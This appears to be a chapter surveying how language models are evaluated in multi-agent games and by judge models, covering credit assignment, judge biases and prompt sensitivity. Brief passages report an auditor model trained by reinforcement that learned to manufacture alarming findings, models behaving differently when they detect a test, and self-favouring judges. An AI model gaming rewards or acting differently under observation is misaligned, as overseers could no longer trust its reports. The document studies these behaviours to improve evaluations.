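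The judge model also rated how well the participants planned and communicated, but these ratings are no substitute for checking the result. On a building task in Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B scored 75 out of 100 for coordination but 0.21 for the result, while GPT-4o mini scored 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 for the result.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result by asking what each member adds. The tester imagines the team assembling one member at a time, measures how much the result changes when a given model joins, and averages this over every possible order. As *Compositional RL* (2026) gives it, the share of model i in a team of n is

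φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every group without model i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is the result that a group achieves.

Suppose A solves 80% of tasks alone, B solves 10% alone, and together they solve 60%. A adds 80 points if it joins first and 60 − 10 = 50 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 65. B adds 10 points if it joins first and takes away 20 if it joins second, so its share is −5. The shares add up to the joint result of 60. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) interprets a negative share as a sign that a participant made the team worse.

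Calculating Shapley values requires a result for every possible team, or 1,023 teams for ten models. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) therefore uses a judge model to estimate contributions when calculating them would take too many model calls. The Shapley value also doesn't distinguish between two players when neither can do anything alone. In Taboo, a describer and a guesser would each score zero alone, so each gets half the joint score however well or badly it played.

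### Why self-play does not predict mixed play

The maze results show that a pair's score doesn't always fall between the two models' self-play scores, so testers can't skip many of these runs by assuming that it does.

| Models A and B | A in self-play | B in self-play | A speaks first | B speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
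| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Some of these differences are small compared with their margins of error, but the 0.16 in the last row is far below both self-play scores. Sonnet 4's results with Gemini may look good partly because the program tends to fail pairs of Sonnets that split up.

Copies of a model share habits, which can help them understand each other. In a sample of maze runs, the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models, after adjusting for the models' strength and company. Self-play also never shows how a model responds to behaviour it doesn't produce itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026)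 found that larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves, but ended up in mutual defection when paired with a small model that defected. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before choosing.

A similar problem arose in a trading game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to pay for GPT-4.1's moves, while Qwen 3 30B kept 6%. GPT-4.1 scored zero in one of the two seats when it played with Qwen without a binding contract. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 16 models and found that most cooperated with other models about as often as with themselves, or less often, so self-play results were closer to an upper limit on cooperation with other models than to a forecast of it.

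Results were more predictable in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in self-play and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one or more copies of o4-mini scored in between. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that self-play scores can be a reasonable guide to how mixed teams will perform when the rules restrict what players can say and both models already understand the game.

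The gap can be much larger for programs that learn a game by playing with copies of themselves. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs trained this way averaged 154 points with the partners they had trained with, and −55 with partners from separate training runs of the same method (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*). Each run had settled on its own arbitrary conventions.

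The researchers then asked language models to write programs that would play well with unknown partners. The models could test their programs only in self-play. In the same kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 138 points when paired with copies of themselves and 137 with programs from its other runs. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 134 in both pairings. In another kitchen, where the players had to agree on a convention during the game, GPT-6 Astra's average still fell from 214 in self-play to 177 with programs from its other runs.

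## Tasks scored by a judge model, and the biases of judges

A program can check whether two models found the way out of a maze, but not whether a translation reads well or a reviewer gave useful advice. Scoring qualities like these usually requires a judge model, whose mistakes can look like real differences between the participants.

### DeepEval's code reviews and translations

In DeepEval's 2023 code review task, one model wrote a short Python program and another commented on its correctness, clarity and efficiency until it had nothing to add. A judge model then read the conversation and scored both participants from 1 to 10, with reasons. It was prompted to assess whether the code met the requirements, whether the programmer had improved it as suggested, and whether the reviewer's feedback was reasonable and practical. Li and Li do not name the judge model in their description of the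 setup, so readers cannot tell whether it was also one of the participants.

Li and Li concluded that GPT-4 was the best programmer and PaLM the worst, but the programmers' average scores all fell between 8.65 and 8.97, and Li and Li gave no margins of error. The scores for each pairing point to a more basic problem.

| Programmer | GPT-4 reviews | ChatGPT reviews | Claude 2 reviews | PaLM reviews | Average |
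|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 8.96 | 8.97 | 8.99 | 8.97 |
| ChatGPT | 8.57 | – | 8.94 | 9.04 | 8.85 |
| Claude 2 | 8.73 | 8.83 | – | 9.01 | 8.86 |
| PaLM | 8.20 | 8.96 | 8.78 | – | 8.65 |

ChatGPT, Claude 2 and PaLM all got their lowest scores when GPT-4 reviewed their code. GPT-4 did not review its own code. On scores from the two reviewers they shared, GPT-4 averaged 8.98 and ChatGPT 8.99, so GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT disappears. PaLM's score varied by 0.76 points depending on the reviewer, more than twice the gap between the best and worst averages.

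GPT-4 probably found more faults than the other reviewers did, and the judge gave the programmer a lower score after reading about them. In one published example, the task was to add up Perrin numbers. This sequence starts with 3, 0, 2, and each later number is the sum of the ones two and three places before it. PaLM's program used the wrong starting numbers and the wrong formula, and GPT-4 pointed out the correct ones. With a less careful reviewer, the judge would have had to find the mistakes by itself.

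A small difference near the top of the scale is also hard to interpret. GPT-4's lead of 0.12 over ChatGPT could come from four programs in every hundred getting a 6 instead of a 9, or from slightly different marks for style in nearly every run. The exercises came from MBPP, a public collection that includes tests for each exercise. Running these tests before and after the review would have shown how often each model's code worked and how much each reviewer helped.

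The translation scores were just as close. The three translators' averages ranged from 8.14 to 8.27 for German to English, from 7.87 to 8.04 for English to French, and from 7.78 to 7.93 for English to Chinese. GPT-4 came first in the two European pairs, and ChatGPT came first in English to Chinese. But when Claude 2 proofread the French for both, ChatGPT scored 8.09 and GPT-4 8.07. Li and Li regard ChatGPT's lead in Chinese as consistent with its wins at idiom solitaire, but a lead of 0.10 adds little to the evidence from those few games. The data included human translations, which could have served as a second check.

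### Auto-Arena

In a later design, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Arena*, automated the questions as well as the grading. One contest goes as follows:

1. An examiner model writes a question in one of eight categories, such as maths, coding or roleplay.
2. Model A answers it. Model B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, which A answers.
3. The two swap roles and repeat the exchange.
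4. In a last round, each criticises and questions the other, and A gives the final answer.
5. Five judge models read the whole debate. Each one chooses A, B or a tie and gives its reasons.
6. The judges read one another's verdicts and may change their own. The majority decides.

The judges are the five highest-ranked models at that point, excluding the two debaters and any models from their families. Each pair of models debates 40 questions. To save money, each of the nine models in the main experiment faced only four opponents of similar rank, which took 18 pairings instead of 36.

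Two randomly chosen judges agreed 53% of the time before the discussion and 64% afterwards. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the 67% agreement among human graders on MT-Bench, an older set of questions. But judges that have read each other's verdicts no longer give independent opinions, so agreement would also rise if they led each other into the same mistake.

Agreement with the user votes on Chatbot Arena is better evidence. Zhao and colleagues measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For nine models it equals

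1 − Σd²/120

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The full method scored 0.917, which means that Σd² was 10. Without the discussion the score was 0.883 (a sum of 14), and without the debates it was 0.867 (a sum of 16). Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the sum by at least 2, and by more if they are further apart in the other ranking. One or two swaps could therefore account for the whole benefit of the discussion.

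After six more models were added, the correlation was 0.921 over 15 models, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.97. Auto-Arena's ranking of these models, which are all now old, clearly resembled the users' ranking. But the correlation can depend heavily on which models are compared. For Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it fell from 0.857 in the first comparison to 0.454 in the second.

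### Agents-as-Peers

Unlike Auto-Arena, *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) has models judge a contest in which they also compete. Each of the 12 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and graded every answer from 1 to 10. The models did not debate. The ranking excludes the scores that models gave themselves, which leaves 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 judgments.

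To check the models' grades, Margalit and colleagues had the models answer two public question sets with known answers, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths), and grade the responses. One researcher also graded some of the answers to questions the models had written.

| Comparison | What each data point is | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from other models and accuracy, TruthfulQA | one model's average | 0.90 |
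| Scores from the model itself and accuracy, TruthfulQA | one model's average | 0.54 |
| Scores from other models and accuracy, GSM8K | one model's average | 0.87 |
| Scores from other models and human grades, own questions | one answer | 0.52 |

The last figure is lower partly because it compares individual answers. When a model's grades are averaged over hundreds of answers, many grading mistakes cancel out, as they did for the maze runs. The narrow range of the human grades, about 90% of which were 7 or higher, probably also lowered the correlation. Because of this narrow range, and because there was only one human grader, 0.52 is a rough estimate.

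According to the human check, only 346 of the 420 questions were different tasks, because several models had written the same puzzles. On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions, although Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower.

A model can also affect its own rank even when self-scores are left out. Suppose one judge marks every answer a point lower than the others would. Each of its rivals loses 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09, while its own score stays the same. Margalit and colleagues checked this by putting every judge's scores on a common scale. No model moved by more than two places, so differences in strictness did not matter much here. The method of turning grades into a ranking mattered more. Elo ratings from the same judgments had a rank correlation of only 0.76 with the ranking by average score.

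### Audits with Petri

A judge model can look for bad behaviour instead of picking a winner. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses one model to probe another and a third to score the result. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI lab.

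In the audits described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model receives a short scenario, such as one about a user in a manic episode whom the model under test might flatter. The auditor invents the user, writes the background instructions, and talks with the model under test for at most 30 turns by default. The auditor can make up tools and their results, or go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as flattery or dangerous actions. It must cite particular messages for each score.

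Petri has over 170 scenarios, and version 3.0 lets testers change the auditor and the target separately. A model may behave differently if it detects a test, so an add-on called Dish runs the target with its real instructions and software.

The scores still depend on the choice of judge, even though the tool has moved to a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' sample command uses Claude models as auditor and judge and an OpenAI model as the target. Someone comparing companies' models should score the same transcripts with judges from more than one of those companies. The tester should also report how often the judge refused to give a score. The software has recorded these refusals as missing values since version 3.0.6. Refusals are probably most common for the most harmful transcripts, so leaving those out could make a target look safer than it is.

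An alarming transcript may also result from the auditor's behaviour rather than the target's. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to be a better auditor. They first rewarded it for transcripts that scored high on a measure of concern derived from Petri. They then tried a yes-or-no reward for audits of targets with a planted hidden behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or present conclusions it had not established.

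Having the judge compare two audits of the same target worked better, and adding harmless targets kept false alarms rare. An ordinary auditor has not had this training, so it may exaggerate less. But including harmless targets is useful in any audit, because a high score means little if they get high scores too.

### Bias and ordinary mistakes

Whether a judge's mistakes affect the ranking depends on how evenly they fall on the participants. Suppose each run either succeeds or fails. The judge passes a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. If a model really succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the judge passes

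q = b + p(a − b)

If *a* and *b* are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap times (a − b). The mistakes shrink the gap but do not change which model is ahead.

In an example with invented numbers, a judge passes 95% of successes and 16% of failures. A model that truly succeeds 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 63.4%, and one that succeeds 55% of the time gets 59.5%. If the judge is biased toward the second model's style and passes 28% of its failures, that model's pass rate rises to 64.9%, above the better model's. Biases that favour a particular participant are therefore much more harmful to a ranking than mistakes that affect all participants equally.

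A model that gives its own answers the highest scores may be right. If it scores them higher than other judges do, it may just be more lenient with all answers. For example, a judge may give its own answers 9.0 on average while the other judges give them 8.5. If it also scores everyone else's answers half a point higher than the other judges do, it isn't favouring itself. To show a bias, a tester has to compare the scores with an independent standard, such as a known answer, or change one thing about an answer while keeping its quality the same.

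### Order, names and self-preference

Margalit and colleagues tested two such changes by having the models grade the same answers three times. The official ranking used a random order and hid the models' names. One of the other runs showed the names, and the other fixed the order.

The model whose answer always came first in the fixed order scored 0.39 points higher than it did in the random order. The largest drop for any later position was 0.16 points. Each position in the fixed order always held the same model, so it is unclear whether another model would have gained as much from being first. Showing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others.

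Most models, though not all, scored their own answers higher than their peers did, even with the names hidden. On TruthfulQA, self-scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with accuracy, much lower than that of peer scores. This means that some models overrated themselves more than others, since a uniform increase would not have changed the correlation. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in how lenient the judges are, because each self-score comes from one judge and each peer score averages 11. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate leniency from a model's preference for its own style.

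The clearest evidence that models favour related models comes from *Agent Island*, where voters favoured finalists made by their own company. Those voters were former players, not neutral judges, but the result is still a good reason to exclude a participant's whole model family from the panel, as Zhao and colleagues did.

### Length and confident wording

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore cut off any reply that went over a set length. This limits the advantage of longer answers but doesn't remove it, because one model can still write up to the limit while the other stops early.

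A longer answer may score higher because it covers more or because the judge is biased toward length. To tell which, a tester can add sentences that only repeat what the answer already says and see whether the score rises. A tester can check for a bias toward confident wording in a similar way, by rewriting a hesitant answer in a firm tone without changing its content.

Rosu and Wang's auditors learned to present conclusions they had not established because it earned them rewards, which suggests that confident wording can raise a score. But training strongly reinforces whatever earns reward, so we can't tell from this result how much a confident tone helps a model without such training.

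### Errors that judges miss

A judge may also miss a problem, particularly in a long record. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with records from research agents, which are models that search for information over many steps and write a report. The team used a model to insert one error into a single step or passage and left the rest unchanged. Two trained annotators checked the resulting 472 pairs. Then 14 judge models scored the original and altered versions separately, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original a higher score.

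The best judges scored the version without the error higher for 45.7% of the reasoning errors, 54.5% of the errors in using tools and 47.5% of the errors in reports. In the other cases, about half, they gave both versions the same score or preferred the one with the error. Because ties counted as failures, the rates below 50% are not worse than guessing. Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, failed on all 140 reasoning errors.

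Judges do much better with a narrow question. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether an output met one specific requirement and compared the answers with human labels in 2,458 cases. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. Random guessing scores 50%.

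| Material | Average length in tokens | Best judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7,100 | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5% |
| Records of coding agents | 49,400 | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators, whose own labels sometimes differed from the final ones. The other judges had more trouble with the long coding records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.4% on reports and 83.0% on coding, but only 72.1% on coding requirements about tool use.

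In one example, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses, saying it has a strict rule against exposing secrets. This violates the rubric's requirement that the assistant not reveal its instructions. The judge marks the requirement as met anyway because the assistant kept the key secret, which is a related criterion but not the one in the rubric.

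Both studies tested GPT-5.4 as a judge. In one, it scored the original above the version with the error for only 37–51% of the planted errors. In the other, its balanced accuracy was about 90% when given a specific requirement to check. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much a specific question helps. But both studies suggest that a general impression of a long transcript is a poor basis for a score.

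### Judging an argument instead of an answer

When participants talk to each other, the judge reads their opinions of one another along with their work, which can help it judge. In one Auto-Arena debate, the question was how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Yi-34B miscounted the repeated letters and made a mistake with the factorials. Claude 3 Haiku pointed out both errors and asked about "BANANA", and Yi made the factorial mistake again. A judge that couldn't do the calculation itself still had good reason to prefer Haiku.

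But false criticism might influence the judge in the same way. In another debate, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo both solved a maths problem correctly. The judges called it a tie when they saw only the first answers, but preferred GPT-4 Turbo after reading the debate. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 Turbo's fuller explanation of the theory. GPT-4 Turbo may have understood the theory better, or it may have presented the same knowledge better. A tester could measure the effect of false criticism by adding a confident but false objection to transcripts and checking how often the verdict changes.

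The judge also has to determine which model deserves credit. In a roleplay task, Command R+ answered in the character's style of speech while Claude 3 Haiku answered plainly, but Haiku adopted the style in later rounds. Zhao and colleagues present this as learning from an opponent, which may be a useful skill. But a judge that only checks whether both models ended up in character gives Haiku credit for Command R+'s idea. The same happens in a code review if the judge rewards the programmer for correct code that uses a formula copied from the reviewer.

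To reduce this problem, the judge can grade each participant's first independent answer separately from what it writes later. If the task produces a draft and a revision, the judge can grade both without seeing the conversation, to measure how much the second participant improved the work.

A conversation also gives the judge more text from which to recognise a model's lab. Desai and colleagues found that some strong models can do this from a single text. But a judge can be biased without recognising the lab if it prefers the way its own model family writes.

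### Swapping the order and hiding names

Randomizing the order would have spread the 0.39-point advantage in *Agents-as-Peers* across all the models, turning the bias into noise, but individual judgments would still have been affected. When comparing two finished answers, a tester can instead show them to the judge in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

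This doesn't work for a debate, because each message responds to the ones before it. The tester has to run the debate again with the positions swapped. In Auto-Arena, model A answers first and also has the last word, and chance decides which model is A. Over 40 debates, about a quarter of pairs would have one model as A at least 24 times. Alternating the positions would make each model A exactly 20 times without adding any debates.

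Hiding the models' names from the judges is easy and removes the effect that Margalit and colleagues measured when the names were shown. It does not hide the models' style, so a tester still has to keep participants and related models off the judging panel.

### Why a panel may average away little

A panel of judges helps most if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of n judges then has a variance of

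σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding judges to the panel shrinks the second part but not the first. The table shows a panel's typical error (standard deviation) as a percentage of a single judge's.

| Judges | No correlation | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% | 82% |
| 11 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 55% | 77% |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging even an unlimited number of judges removes less than a quarter of the error. The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every judge scores long answers half a point too high, their average will also be half a point too high, no matter how many judges there are.

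Majority votes have the same limit. Suppose five judges are each wrong 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. If instead all five are wrong on the same 20% of cases and make independent mistakes on the rest, with each still wrong 30% of the time overall, the majority is wrong 21% of the time. Adding more judges who share those errors cannot bring this below 20%.

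In *Agents-as-Peers*, the scores of two judges had an average correlation of 0.61. This figure can't be used as ρ in the formula, which concerns shared errors, because judges also agree when they are right. To estimate shared errors, a tester needs cases with known answers. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of these cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, the second judge adds little.

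The evidence that panels help is modest. In Auto-Arena, discussion between judges improved the ranking by an amount that one or two swaps in the order could explain, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment did not compare the panel with a single judge. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting made checking requirements more reliable, but each additional vote helped less. A mixed panel is still a sensible precaution against one company's preferences, but its size is a poor measure of its reliability.

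### Rubrics and smaller pieces

A rubric breaks a general judgment into specific questions. In tests by Wang, He and colleagues, using a rubric to score single passages of a report raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 23.2% to 56.9%. But for single steps of an agent's work, a rubric lowered Qwen3 32B's rate from 34.3% to 21.4% and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's. The team thinks weaker judges have trouble distinguishing between several criteria.

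Every model tested detected more errors when it judged smaller pieces. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 detected 37.1% of the errors when it scored a whole record and 55.7% when it scored single steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. But a judge needs the full record to detect some problems, such as a report that drifts away from its topic.

Rubrics may help partly because they reduce ties, which the study counted as failures. A single whole-number score produces many ties. The average of several rubric scores has more possible values, so ties are rarer even if the judge is no better at detecting errors. A better test would report ties separately from cases in which the judge preferred the version with the error.

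Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the rubric requirements they had collected as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Checking several requirements in one request saved money but lowered accuracy.

### Human labels and executable tests

Human labels let a tester measure a judge's errors and correct for them. Solving the earlier formula for the true success rate gives

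p = (q − b)/(a − b)

The earlier example had *a* = 95% and *b* = 16%, which is a balanced accuracy of 89.5%, close to the best judge's result on coding records. If this judge passes 20% of a model's runs, the true success rate is only about 5%. Most of the passes are mistakes, because the model fails most of its runs and the judge passes 16% of those failures. A judge with high accuracy can therefore greatly overstate a model's success rate on hard tasks.

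The correction requires enough labels. With 100 human-identified failures, an estimate of *b* near 16% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The tester also needs labels for each participant, because using the same pair of error rates for all of them would not correct for any favouritism. The people labelling should not see the models' names or the judge's verdict. Like judge models, they can favour well-presented answers, so they should look up the answers to factual questions.

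Where tests exist for code, running them is usually better than using a judge model. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the program or how persuasively it is presented. But tests can pass a wrong program if they don't cover the input that makes it fail, and they cannot assess clarity or tact. Maths tasks with numerical answers have similar advantages, provided the scoring software can read the model's notation.

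For a mixed task such as code review, the tester can use tests for correctness and a judge model for the quality of the comments. The two scores are best published separately, because in a combined score, a generous score from the judge could hide that the program doesn't work.

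## Experiments that change one feature of the protocol

A result can depend on how the tester set up the task, even when the scoring is sound. To find out how much, researchers keep the models fixed and change one detail, such as the opponent's name, the wording of the rules or the number of past rounds a participant can see.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, varied what they told models about their opponents. Two models played a 20-round public goods game, and each received 10 points per round. The software multiplied their combined contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally, so each point contributed gave both players 0.8 points.

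GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Each model got a "collective" instruction to put the common good first, a "selfish" instruction to maximise its own payoff, or only the rules ("neutral"), which makes nine pairings of instructions. For each pairing, the models played 100 games in which the prompt called the opponent "another AI agent" and 100 in which it falsely gave the model's own name as the opponent's. The players exchanged only numbers, so neither could recognise the other's writing style.

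The table shows how the average contribution per round changed when the prompt named the model as its own opponent. It covers the pairings where both players had the same instruction and includes a second study with different prompts.

| Model | Collective, study 1 | Collective, study 2 | Neutral, study 1 | Neutral, study 2 | Selfish, study 1 | Selfish, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
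| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, collective models paid in less when told they were playing against themselves, and selfish models paid in more. A selfish Qwen3 had the largest shift in any pairing, at 4.2 points.

A missing instruction may explain the selfish results. In the paper's appendix, the prompt for selfish models that are told they are playing themselves omits the instruction to be selfish, although the main text includes it. If the software used the appendix version, those figures compare a selfish model with a neutral one, and the opponent's name may have contributed little to the change. Pairings without a selfish player don't have this problem, and their largest shift was still 3.4 points.

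Both players' prompts also changed at once, so a model may have been reacting to its partner. Llama 4's contributions moved in the same direction as Qwen3's in all nine pairings. The first round gives the clearest evidence because neither player has seen the other's contribution yet. In that round, every model except Llama 4 showed gaps of two to three points.

Long and Teplica ran the second study partly because Sonnet 4's responses had sometimes included comments on the prompts, which repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. A response in one game included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder". For the new study, they had another model reword the prompts, removed the reminders and stopped asking for reasons before each contribution. The average size of the shift across all models and pairings fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. Only two of the 36 shifts were larger than one point,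 and 14 changed direction, though many of these were too small to distinguish from zero.

Long and Teplica describe the effect as slightly less pronounced, which seems to understate a fall of more than three quarters. Because they changed three things at once, the study can't show which change mattered. Testing every combination of the three would take eight versions of the prompt.

In the third study, four copies of one model played each other, so the prompt was accurate when it named the model as its own opponent. With the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt gave the name, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 also contributed more, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly. The reversal under the collective instruction may not be due to playing real copies, because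 the four-player game also had different incentives. Each point now returned only 0.4 points to the player who contributed it.

These results support the anonymity part of the fairness condition, because a name in the prompt can change how a model plays before its opponent has done anything. Other features of a prompt can matter too, since rewording the prompts and no longer asking for reasons changed the results about as much as the name had.

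### The same rules in other words

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao et al., 2026) reports an experiment that changed only the layout of an instruction. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each prompted to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when this advice was written as two sentences of prose, but in only 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list.

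The list was worded differently from the prose, but the wording is unlikely to be the cause. When a third version put almost exactly the list's words into a table, GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 97% of rounds. The largest difference between layouts was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk mattered less, with a maximum difference of 19 points for GPT-5.2.

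Ye and colleagues also had each model play four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. Against these, GPT-5.2's results with the prose and list prompts differed by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. The gap was also larger in self-play for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. In self-play, the layout changes both players' behaviour, and each then responds to the other's. Testing the prompts only against simple programs would therefore have understated the effect of layout for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini.

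The wording of a prompt can also change a ranking. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament of six models at Kuhn poker, a game played with three cards, using five prompts that gave the same rules. Models frequently swapped places in the ranking between prompts. The paper calls the prompts nearly equivalent, but one addresses the player as a gladiator and another as a spy, so this is a harsher test than ordinary rewording. It also did not compare repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the swaps may be due to chance.

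Some results are less sensitive to wording. In a small check with GPT-4o, *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) found that rewriting the prompts barely changed how a greedy player split money in an ultimatum game. An apparent effect of wording can also be caused by a software fault. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reported that two models stopped bluffing completely when the rules were presented differently, but the new prompts had left the game history out of the log, and the analysis counted the missing data as zero bluffs.

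### Names and order of the actions

The order in which a prompt lists two options can determine a model's choice. In matching pennies, one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested Qwen3.8 27B on a version with unequal prizes and different letters for the options. At the lowest of three prize settings, the model in one role chose whichever option the prompt listed first at least 97.5% of the time. At the two higher settings, the order made almost no difference.

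Across all versions, the model chose that option 50.4% of the time. Anyone who knew the prompt could have predicted nearly every move, even though the average looks like that of a player who mixes choices unpredictably. Randomising the order removes the bias only from the average, so the tester should also publish the results for each order.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* drew one of six pairs of letters to label the options in each repeated game and shuffled the order of the options every round. Letters can affect a model's choices even when it reads the game correctly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), new labels hardly affected what models inferred about their opponents, but a preference for particular letters still influenced the models' actions.

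A model may also have a real bias that doesn't explain its results. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, tested small models on a new strategy game that they could not have seen in training. When they chose from a numbered list of legal moves, some lost most of their games to a program that moved at random. "End turn" always came last in the list, so Lucca reran the games of two models with the list shuffled. The Llama model still picked the first option 62% of the time, compared with the 22% expected by chance, but neither model's win rate changed by more than luck could explain.

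### How much history each participant sees

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80. Copies of seven open models played four games about cooperation, for up to 500 rounds each. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, models cooperated less as they saw more history. Some of these declines were large enough to change a comparison between models, but others were small. In a game about trust, for example, Mistral 7B's cooperation rate fell from 37.8% with two rounds visible to 34.8% with 80.

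| Cooperation in the public goods game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.9% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |

The last three models appear about equally cooperative when shown two rounds, but with 80 rounds GPT-OSS 120B almost never cooperates, while the other two cooperate about half the time.

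In the trust game, Liu and colleagues still showed models 80 past rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Most models became much more cooperative, so the length of the prompt wasn't the main reason they had been less cooperative before. Models probably keep responding to old betrayals when a long record still shows them.

Giving participants unequal histories can also affect cooperation. When one copy of Llama 4 Scout received a record of two rounds and the other received 80, the copy with the longer record cooperated 28 percentage points less often. Histories could easily become unequal by accident if two participants use different harnesses and one harness trims old messages sooner.

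### Seats and speaking order in larger groups

With more than two participants, the order can matter more than it did in the maze task. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) had four copies of a model assess 5,760 applications in a chain, acting as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. It tested all 24 possible orders. With Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 97.8%. The rate was lower when the risk manager or the regulator came early, so the first opinions seem to have influenced the later ones.

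Speaking order may affect stronger models less. In Xu and colleagues' debates, the stronger model lost influence when it spoke last, but it lost less when it was further ahead of the others in ability.

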